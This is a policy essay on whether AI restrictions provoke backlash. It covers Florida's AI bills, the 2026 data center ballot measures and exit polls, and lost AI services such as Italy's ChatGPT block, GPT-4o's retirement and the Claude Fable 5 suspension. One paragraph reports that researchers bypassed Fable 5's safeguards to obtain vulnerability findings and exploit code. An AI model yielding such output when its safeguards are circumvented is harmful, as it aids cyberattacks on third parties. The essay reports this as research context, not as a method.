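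DeSantis issued a statewide stay-at-home order at the beginning of April 2020, and Florida's schools stayed closed for the rest of that school year, so Joy is not quite right to call him the governor who refused lockdowns and school closures. He then reopened faster than most governors. His administration told schools to offer in-person classes in August, and in September he lifted nearly all the state's limits on businesses. In 2021 he banned vaccine passports and school mask mandates, and by then he was one of the country's best-known opponents of restrictions.

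His main AI proposal, the "AI Bill of Rights", was mostly about children and consumers. It would have required parental consent before minors could talk to companion chatbots, which imitate emotional relationships, and made these bots remind users that they are not human. Neither requirement would have slowed the training of a frontier model. Companies would have had 45 days to correct a violation before facing fines of up to $50,000, according to WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026).

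DeSantis's language went further than the bill. WLRN's *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026) reports that he said in March 2026, "There needs to be a way to pull the plug." Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, appeared beside him that day. Tegmark compared AI companies to drugmakers, which must run clinical trials before they sell a product.

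The state Senate passed the bill 35 to 2, but the House never gave it a hearing during the regular session. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker, said the House agreed with the White House that AI rules should be federal. Trump's administration had contacted him to discourage the bill. DeSantis brought it back for a special session in the spring, and it failed again. Perez and DeSantis had clashed over many other subjects, so loyalty to Trump was not the speaker's only reason to block it.

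DeSantis did win a law on data centers, SB 484. State regulators must now try to ensure that large data centers pay the full cost of their electricity service, so that households don't subsidize them. The law also confirms that local governments can refuse to host the centers, but it lets those governments keep proposals secret for up to a year, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). DeSantis called the law both "watered down" and a strong first step.

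James Uthmeier, his former chief of staff, whom he had appointed attorney general, took the most drastic step. Uthmeier had sued OpenAI in June 2026, after a gunman who had allegedly used ChatGPT killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. On September 28 he asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists some of his other requests, such as keeping ChatGPT from minors, as applying only in Florida, but it lists no such limit for the request on new models.

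In effect, a Republican official was asking a judge to impose a conditional pause on a leading AI company. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, all claims under the kind of existing law that Lind and Trump consider sufficient. Relying on existing law is therefore not always the milder course, because a judge could in principle use a consumer protection statute to stop more than Congress has been willing to.

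Uthmeier also used the companies' own warnings against them. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him as saying that Sam Altman could join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry, not just one company.

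DeSantis does not trust Washington to do this work, however. According to La Nación's *Ron DeSantis, gobernador de Florida, sobre las empresas de IA*, he warned in mid-September that AI companies were seeking federal intervention to secure a privileged position and keep out competitors, and might later expect a bailout. Strom had a similar suspicion, but it led him to dismiss the alarm.

In October Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. He was talking about hacks and scams, which he distinguished from catastrophic risks. DeSantis replied, "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us," according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*. During the pandemic DeSantis wanted people to be free to take more risk than the experts advised, and on AI he wants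 the state to protect them from potential harm, but in both cases he objects to unelected people making the decision.

DeSantis may also have a simpler motive, political ambition. Inquisitr's *Is Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Using AI Fears to Reclaim the Spotlight?* relays an NBC report in which an adviser called his position "kind of a no-brainer", since his likely rivals for the 2028 presidential nomination, JD Vance and Marco Rubio, both favor AI. An aide said he was worried about chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves. He could be acting from both ambition and concern. If he is acting from ambition, he must at least believe that Republican primary voters will reward skepticism about AI.

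### How Republicans voted, and what their voters think

In every recorded vote on these measures, most Republicans sided with the states or with consumers against the industry. Republicans hold large majorities in both chambers of Florida's legislature, so most must have voted for the bills that passed there. The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026) gives the final votes on SB 484.

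| Measure | Chamber | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws | US Senate, July 2025 | 99–1 |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Florida Senate, March 2026 | 35–2 |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Florida House, 2026 regular session | No hearing |
| Florida data center law | Florida Senate, 2026 | 31–6 |
| Florida data center law | Florida House, 2026 | 92–16 |

Trump and his allies had more success keeping a bill off the floor, as in the row without a vote, than winning a vote on one. The industry has also been trying to change the votes. In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two political committees that would target skeptics of AI. One of the largest pro-AI committees gave $5 million to Byron Donalds, then the favorite to succeed DeSantis.

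None of these was a vote on slowing AI development. A Republican who wants parents to control chatbots and data centers to pay for their own power may still vote against a pause, particularly if the president calls it a gift to China. Most of the party's leaders have followed Trump on that question. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that he later promised not to hinder the industry.

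Republican voters are less united behind him. In September, 54% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so most had not yet accepted the view that the warnings are a mere panic. The polls do not show whether COVID has anything to do with this. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62% of Republicans wanted fewer pandemic restrictions than their area had. If the two samples are comparable, at least 16% of Republicans must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 116%, and as many as 54% could. To find out whether resentment of lockdowns makes people more or less willing to restrain AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both. An experiment that mentioned COVID to a random half of them before asking about an AI pause would be better still.

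Republicans are also hearing conflicting messages from prominent members of their party. Woolf quotes Allen as observing that Trump signals to his supporters that technology executives are the good guys, while Blackburn and Greene signal the opposite. As long as that continues, a Republican can favor AI rules without feeling disloyal to the party. But Greene left Congress in January 2026 and DeSantis leaves office a year later, so two of the best-known Republican skeptics will have less power to act on their views when the next Congress takes up AI.

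## Data center moratoria and the November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers and backed restrictions almost everywhere. These measures were the closest any vote had come to testing public support for a costly restriction on AI. The same day, Democrats who had promised to halt data center construction won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

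The number of ballot measures on data centers grew quickly in 2026. In early April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures. One had already passed in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% voted to require public approval of large tax incentives. By October 20, Ballotpedia (2026) counted 49 measures in 13 states. According to MultiState, which tracks legislation, communities turned to local ballots after Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium.

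### What the measures did

The data center votes in ten states were local, and many of the measures were not bans, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes all ten states as voting to ban data centers. The most common kind of measure, particularly in the Midwest, capped a facility's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That is roughly what 20,000 American homes use on average, and the largest AI sites now planned would draw more than 50 times as much. Voters in Maine approved a 180-day moratorium. In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

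Ohio had about half of the measures. The table gives examples from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Place in Ohio | What was at stake | Vote on the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Granville | A ban on data centers | 82% |
| Piqua | A ban on data centers above 25 megawatts | 67% |
| Wilmington | Reversing the rezoning of more than 500 acres next to a proposed site | At least 79% |
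| Perry | Making developers who want tax breaks post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue | 87% |
| Grove City | A citywide vote on any development above set limits for land, power or water | 54.6% |
| Monroeville | An advisory question on allowing data centers | 87% |

In Piqua, a city of 20,000, for example, Meta plans a $1 billion data center that would draw up to 1,400 megawatts, according to *US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures* (Stanciuc, 2026). The cap voters approved is less than a fiftieth of that. They wrote it into the city charter, so a later city commission cannot simply repeal it as it could an ordinary local law. On the same ballot, they recalled three members of the commission, including the mayor, with at least 70% voting for each recall.

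The cap may not stop Meta. In many states, a developer with final approval has a vested right to build under the old rules, and WVXU expects most Ohio projects that have permits or are already under construction to go ahead. The measure is most certain to affect future proposals.

The backlash in Piqua was against the city's policy of welcoming a data center. Residents organized to reverse that policy and remove the people responsible for it. They wanted a restriction, unlike the people who organized against restrictions during the pandemic. A high vote for the cap therefore does not show that people would tolerate a restriction that burdened them.

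### How many measures passed

Most reports give the result as 40 out of 41, which is CNBC's tally, based on Ballotpedia's data and later results. Lower figures come mostly from unfinished counts. News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026), a report by the news service Stateline, used data from the website Data Centers on the Ballot. Late on election night, 33 restrictions had passed or were leading, and about a dozen places had not reported. By early the next morning, the same site listed 45 measures, of which 33 had passed, six were on track to pass, one had lost and five had no data, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a later count, apparently from the firm behind that site, with 44 approved and one lost.

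The totals of 41 and 45 differ because the two trackers counted different things. CNBC's tally of 21 measures in Ohio matches WVXU's list only if one counts Wilmington's four rezoning votes separately and excludes the recalls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports two losses, while the others report one. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives Ballotpedia's figure for the whole year, 46 of 47, which includes six votes from earlier in the year.

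The percentages WVXU published on November 10 are unofficial until county election boards certify them. Certification is unlikely to change much, because the narrowest win on WVXU's list was 53% and most were above 65%.

These places, however, were not typical of the country. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people rarely collect signatures against a data center unless they expect one nearby. National exit polls are better evidence of how widespread the opposition is. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

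### The Texas campaign

Much more data center construction was at stake in the Texas governor's race than in all the local measures. Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data center capacity expected in 2028, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Curi (2026), *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had wanted Texas to be the center of AI development. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, blamed him for the speed of construction and called the state the "wild west of data centers".

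Abbott then changed course. By August he was pushing to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax breaks, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some, and that the state shut down its automatic permit system. Hinojosa, who went on to win, called the permit halt a pause in name only.

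She has promised to keep a moratorium on construction until Texas has laws on data centers' power and water demands, air pollution and effect on property rights. Legislators have until their session ends in the middle of 2027 to pass them. Like the Sanders bill in Congress, her moratorium has no fixed end date and depends on legislators to act. If they failed to agree, she would have to lift it without the protections she promised or extend it indefinitely.

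SemiAnalysis expects Abbott's halt to have little effect on data centers planned for 2027, because most are already under construction, but says a pause of more than six months would cause extended delays in Texas. If Hinojosa's moratorium began as soon as Abbott's halt ended, the combined pause would pass six months in March.

The governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia made looser promises. Amy Acton's "conditional moratorium" in Ohio would require companies to pay all of their utility costs and hire only union labor, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*. A company that accepted those terms could presumably still build. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia also favors restrictions, but their form is unclear. None of the three can carry out these promises until they take office in January 2027. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide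 moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest type, in the summer of 2026. That is too recent to show how people react to a long halt.

### The exit poll figure of 56%

In NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major factor. Many reports on the election quote the combined figure of 56%, though UA.News credits it to CNBC. The figure does not cover votes on the local measures.

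News reports paraphrase the question differently. Engadget refers to "AI and data centers", Reason to "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin only to "data centers". A voter who feared losing a job to AI but had no data center nearby could have said yes to Engadget's version and no to Nazzaro and Frazin's. If the poll used Engadget's wording, the 56% cannot be read as the share of voters moved by data centers alone.

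The figure is also less impressive beside those for other issues. Respondents could call any number of issues major, and CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters did so for each of the cost of living and government corruption. When NBC asked voters before the election to choose the single most important issue, only 3% chose AI data centers. Reason replies that almost nobody would have chosen them in 2024, and that many who chose the cost of living were partly thinking of electricity bills. That is plausible, but the link to electricity bills would make data centers part of an older complaint about prices.

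### What voters were supporting

WVXU's reporter in Ohio heard most about electricity bills, but also about noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept quiet about projects. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by the researchers who ran an August survey, reports that 65% of 1,000 adults opposed building data centers in their communities. When asked to explain their views in their own words, people most often cited environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI or the industry (13%) and utility costs (10%).

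Even the 13% overstates fear of advanced AI, because it includes people who simply dislike technology companies. One respondent wanted AI proven safe before anyone deployed it widely, which is close to the argument for a pause. But more than twice as many people mentioned the environment as fell into this 13%. Utility costs ranked surprisingly low, given how often campaigners and reporters connected data centers with electricity bills, though people who mentioned water or energy use may have been thinking partly of the price.

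Open-ended answers record the first thing that comes to mind, so they may miss a more general unease about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, thinks data centers stand for both higher energy prices and the fear of being replaced by AI. But the correlation between voters' views of AI and of data centers does not show which came first. Someone whose bills went up after a data center opened could easily have come to dislike AI because of it.

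The Ohio results suggest that voters objected more to data centers than to development in general. Measures that capped or banned data centers won with 61% to 82% of the vote, while three that applied to large developments of any kind won with only 53%, 54.6% and 60%. The only measure that failed anywhere in the country fits this pattern. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, rejected a rule that would merely have required public hearings on large industrial projects, including data centers. The evidence is limited, because the four broader measures were all in small places and the towns differed in other ways.

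Poll results depend heavily on how the question describes a data center. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) told registered voters that data centers power the internet used for remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, and 49% favored having one in their community while 40% opposed it. Opinion hardened later in the year, which explains part of the gap with NBC's 76%. But a Gallup poll also released in May found that a majority had concerns about data center construction in their area, so the wording probably mattered too. Two October polls of Ohioans also differed. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction in one poll. In the other, reported by FOX 2 Detroit, 57% favored legal restrictions and power caps.

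Someone could reasonably vote against a nearby data center and also oppose a pause in AI training, or the reverse. If Piqua blocks a data center, its residents avoid the noise and power lines even if the company builds in another county or state and trains the same model there. A training pause would not reduce existing noise or electricity bills.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, said after the election that voters want rules for AI and data centers. The ballot measures are direct evidence only of support for data center rules.

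The votes are also weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than they seem. Lockdowns took away things people already had, such as open schools and paid work. The data center restrictions mainly meant giving up jobs and tax revenue that had not yet arrived. Voters knew they were giving up some of this, since earlier CBS polling had found that more people thought data centers would be good for local tax revenue than bad for it. But refusing a future benefit is easier than losing a present one, and nobody who voted for a ban lost access to an AI service.

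In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) links the vote to the pandemic, arguing that voters want to slow change down and protect what they have, and that Democrats suffered for promising too much transformation during the crises of 2020. On this view, a person who resented the lockdowns and now opposes a data center is being consistent, because both came from outside and disrupted life at home. Such voters would be more likely to support an AI pause if they saw AI, rather than the government's order, as the disruption.

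### Whether a shared cause becomes a partisan one

In the summer of 2026, candidates of both parties were running against data centers. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* describes several Republican campaigns. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally, attacked his Democratic opponent for governor as "data center David Crowley". In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity accused the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, of being too welcoming to developers, and Shapiro imposed new rules on the developers. Chuck Gray won a House primary in Wyoming after calling for a federal ban. The Post Millennial's *Voters deliver backlash against data centers, AI* reports that a co-founder of Conserve Ohio, which helped residents draft ten of the state's measures, had been a Trump delegate at the 2024 Republican convention.

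Democrats emphasized the issue more in the biggest races and won many of them. Sherrod Brown's advertisements called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers," and Brown beat him 50% to 45.1% in Ohio, which Trump had carried three times. Democratic groups also attacked Republican House members for their 2025 votes to stop states from regulating AI, and Curi reports that challengers who used AI policy against incumbents unseated them in four states.

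The August survey suggests that a party divide already exists. It found that 76% of Democrats opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of Republicans, a gap about as wide as the one on whether AI is developing too fast. Opponents of data centers were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. The researchers suggest that the issue helped the party, but people who had already chosen a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's position on data centers.

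The overall result is poor evidence that the issue decided elections. Exit polls put Trump's approval at 38%, and voters most often chose the economy and the state of democracy as the most important issues. Reason also cites an analysis of advertising that found Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so that the subject no longer set the parties apart. Democrats in harder races may also have used the issue more because they needed Republican votes.

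Republican voters have so far not followed Trump on data centers. He told Americans that they should refuse data centers if they wanted to live in squalor, but most Republicans in the exit polls still opposed having one in their community. In 2020, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats split over the lockdowns within weeks. The difference is probably that people can judge a data center from their electricity bill or the noise next door without relying on a politician, and that many other Republican leaders declined to repeat Trump's message. Hardly anyone can observe a training run, so people would find it harder to judge a pause on training without relying on politicians.

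The parties could still move apart once Democrats are in charge of the restrictions. Republicans such as Garrity could attack Democrats for welcoming data centers, but they cannot say that of a governor who has halted construction. If a county then lost a school budget or a large employer, Republicans would naturally attack the moratorium. Abbott's example is also discouraging for Republicans who want to keep opposing data centers, because he reversed himself six weeks before the election and still lost. But Republicans who defend data centers would be arguing against a majority of their own voters. In Ohio, the measures passed by wide margins, and a poll found little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas. That gives Republicans there a strong reason to leave the local limits alone.

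### The counter-reaction

The industry fought the measures and outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group with an interest in exaggerating the figure. The spending evidently did not persuade many voters. Seven large companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already signed Trump's ratepayer protection pledge, which commits them to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need. Company officials told Axios that the companies would also expand job training and community funds. By making these promises, the companies accept that the complaints are about local costs. Keeping the promises should reduce some of the opposition, but not among people who distrust AI.

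Other businesses were less united. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimated that past and planned investment in the state's data centers would reach $40 billion by 2030, and the chamber warned that communities with restrictions would suffer. In the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), Lindsey Short, who handles the association's energy policy, opposed a proposed statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts but said the frustration behind it "does not come out of nowhere". The proposal did not reach the November ballot, and its supporters are still collecting signatures.

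Some data center owners may even gain from the limits. The National Law Review, which advises developers to plan around them, points out that existing facilities will face less new competition and could charge higher rents. Companies that already have permits and electricity therefore have a reason to accept or even defend the rules. Patashnik and Weaver ask whether a policy creates its own supporters, and in this case those supporters could include part of the industry it restricts.

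Construction workers have more to lose from a halt. Acton's terms would protect union members as long as companies accept the terms and keep building. A flat moratorium such as Hinojosa's offers workers no comparable protection while it lasts, and a Democratic governor would find it harder to ignore complaints from laid-off electricians than from Meta.

Investors reacted nervously, and analysts' estimates vary because they measure different things. Goldman Sachs says that states likely to restrict data centers account for about 45% of planned American capacity. According to Curi, nearly two thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays, though most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently. Analysts in a Reuters report carried by the Free Press Journal considered tighter regulation more likely than broad bans and thought that projects might move to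 other states. They also doubted that slower construction would reduce demand for AI computing. If they are right, local bans will affect where AI runs much more than how fast it develops, and a shortage of new centers would raise the price of AI for customers everywhere.

The White House has continued to support the industry. Trump admitted in August that data centers "could use a little public relations help", but said he would want one if he were a governor or a mayor. Days after the midterms, he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad. Penalties would discourage companies from moving projects overseas, the most obvious response to being turned away at home, and would leave them more dependent on the communities that had just voted against them.

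## When people lost access to AI services they used

A few decisions have taken away AI services that people were already using, which makes them more like the lockdowns than the limits on data centers are. Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in 2025 and again in 2026, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5.

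### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data until the company complied with privacy law. The authority announced the order the next day, with immediate effect, according to the news agency AGI's *“Raccolta illecita di dati”, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to people in Italy.

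The Garante used a power in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that lets national authorities limit or ban data processing. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority's president issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and that the board ratified it on April 8. The authority's objections were about data protection, not the dangers that an AI pause is supposed to prevent. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. Garante Privacy's final decision (2024) adds that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, although it was meant for users over 13. A data breach on March 20 had also exposed some users' conversations and payment details.

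The authority then gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet its conditions for ending the block (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI had to inform people, respect their rights over their data and establish a legal basis for using it. The company added an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and ChatGPT returned on April 28.

Software developers complained online that they had lost part of their daily routine and that Italian firms would fall behind. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister and leader of the right-wing League, called the Garante's order hypocritical because nearly all online services raise privacy questions. Others approved, including Razzante (2023), who welcomed the order as a timely halt in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*. On an Italian mailing list about internet policy, one complaint was that the Garante had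 not explained in the order why it was urgent, and Antonio (2023) guessed that the data breach was the reason. A party leader had taken the users' side within days, as Trump did with the lockdown protesters. But the Garante had named its conditions, and OpenAI met them before a lasting campaign could form.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment. They tracked activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared how it changed among Italian users and among users in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any difference is the effect of the block.

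In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, from a base of only about 2.4%. The effect then disappeared. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, nor did any measure among users with no listed organization.

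The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at four working days before and after the block. It found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced programmers, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT. One explanation is that in 2023 ChatGPT often wrote faulty code that beginners could not recognize as faulty. It may also have distracted them.

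A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. The three estimates are based on different measures and samples, so they do not directly contradict one another. Together they suggest that the loss was brief and, for most programmers, small. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available during the block.

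Many Italians also looked for a way around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italian search activity would have been without the block. Google's 100-point index of VPN searches was 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by 9% to 10%. *Beyond Code* reports that VPN searches fell back once the block ended. Searches do not show how many people got through, but someone who can restore a service in ten minutes has little reason to protest its loss. The mild reaction in Italy is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a block they could not evade.

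### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI made a commercial decision to withdraw GPT-4o. No government required it, so the protests were not a backlash against public policy. But they show how attached some people had become to a particular model.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Complaints filled a public question session with Sam Altman, and some subscribers canceled, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). About a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers on the $20-a-month plan. By August 12 all paying users had it by default, according to VentureBeat, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

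Some protesters complained of losing a model they relied on or felt attached to, while others objected mainly to having no say. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 6–14 that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. Some people called it a friend and wrote of grief. Among the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. That fits control aversion, but only 31 posts used such strong words, and the sample came from 381 accounts.

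The second withdrawal was permanent. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had reported about 800 million weekly users the previous October, so 0.1% could have been about 800,000 people. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among people with access was higher than 0.1%.

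Users tried harder to stop this withdrawal. The Free Press Journal reported that more than 20,000 people signed a petition and that some users in China also organized, although ChatGPT is blocked there. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and argued that two weeks was not ample notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. Developers could still reach a version of the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company did not restore it to ChatGPT.

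Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement, stayed high for a while, then gradually declined. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 29% cited users' rights. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2% were mainly about finding an alternative. An AI model did the classifying, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

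The movement's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each. The posts drew about 58 million views over eight months, a third of what Jacob Coxon's single post about the dangers of AI received in September 2026. Wu's count misses replies, deleted posts and protests on other websites. Still, several hundred million people used ChatGPT in August 2025, and nearly all of them apparently accepted GPT-5 as a replacement, or at least did not campaign against it.

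### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Of the three cases, Fable 5 most closely resembles a precautionary measure against a frontier model. Anthropic released the model in early June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without an export license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

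CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept running. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

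The government was worried about cyberattacks. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*, researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same. Nobody had shown that the flaw had led to a real attack.

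Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That was probably the number of people who could use the model, since few would have come to rely on it within days of its release. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The statement also apologized to customers and described the order as a misunderstanding, so many users first heard about the restriction from the company contesting it. The developer Simon Willison (2026) commented "Well this is nuts" when he linked to the statement the next day.

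Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* adds that government researchers had tested the safeguards. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organizations.

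News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes company officials traveling to Washington to settle the matter. None of the accounts cited here mentions an organized campaign by users, or a politician who campaigned over the loss of Fable 5. However, Victor Davis Hanson noted in his column that AI companies and safety advocates objected to the order. Party politics may have muted the response, because the order came from a Republican administration that opposes mandatory licensing of AI models. The politicians most likely to denounce government interference would have had to criticize their own president.

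### What short losses can predict

| Case | Who decided | What people lost | How long | Whom critics blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | The whole service, in one country | Four weeks | The authority |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | One model in ChatGPT | A few days for paying users, permanently for others | OpenAI and Altman |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | One model in ChatGPT, for paying users | Permanently | OpenAI |
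| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department, though Anthropic widened the effect | Anthropic's most powerful public model, worldwide | 18 days | The government |

Critics mostly blamed whoever had made the decision. So if a government takes away an AI service people like, Americans' distrust of AI companies might not protect supporters of AI restrictions from blame, though they may expect it to. Customers could side with a company they otherwise dislike, and the company can reach all of them at once with its own account of what happened.

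The two government restrictions also ended too soon to show how people react to a long one. In Michigan, the first large protest against the stay-at-home order took place about three weeks after the order began, when most Americans still supported such orders. Polling that stopped then would have missed most of the backlash. By contrast, protests over the permanent loss of GPT-4o faded within weeks of its retirement, but the people who lost it could switch to a similar model in the same app.

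Every group had an alternative, whether a VPN, GPT-5 or an older Claude model. A lasting order that shut down all the leading models would leave people with much weaker ones, and a VPN would not help if the companies had switched their models off worldwide. ChatGPT alone now has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom use it for work or school. Scaling up the #keep4o protests to that number would not reliably predict the reaction. The protesters were unusually attached to their model, so most users would probably react less strongly to losing it, but the protesters also lost much less than someone with no comparable service left would lose.

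Most proposed AI measures would not cause this kind of loss. GPT-4o disappeared because OpenAI had newer models to replace it, and a pause on training new ones might have kept it available longer. The three cases are more relevant to a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, or to a superintelligence ban that a regulator applied to existing products. For measures like those, they show that complaints would start within hours and that some politicians might take them up, but not how large or lasting the opposition would be.

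An experiment could help fill that gap. Economists have paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks and measured how their lives changed. A similar study of ChatGPT would show how much people depend on it and whether they adjust to losing it. It would still understate the anger at a real shutdown, because participants would have agreed to give up ChatGPT and would know when they would get it back.

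## What would decide whether an AI pause meets a backlash

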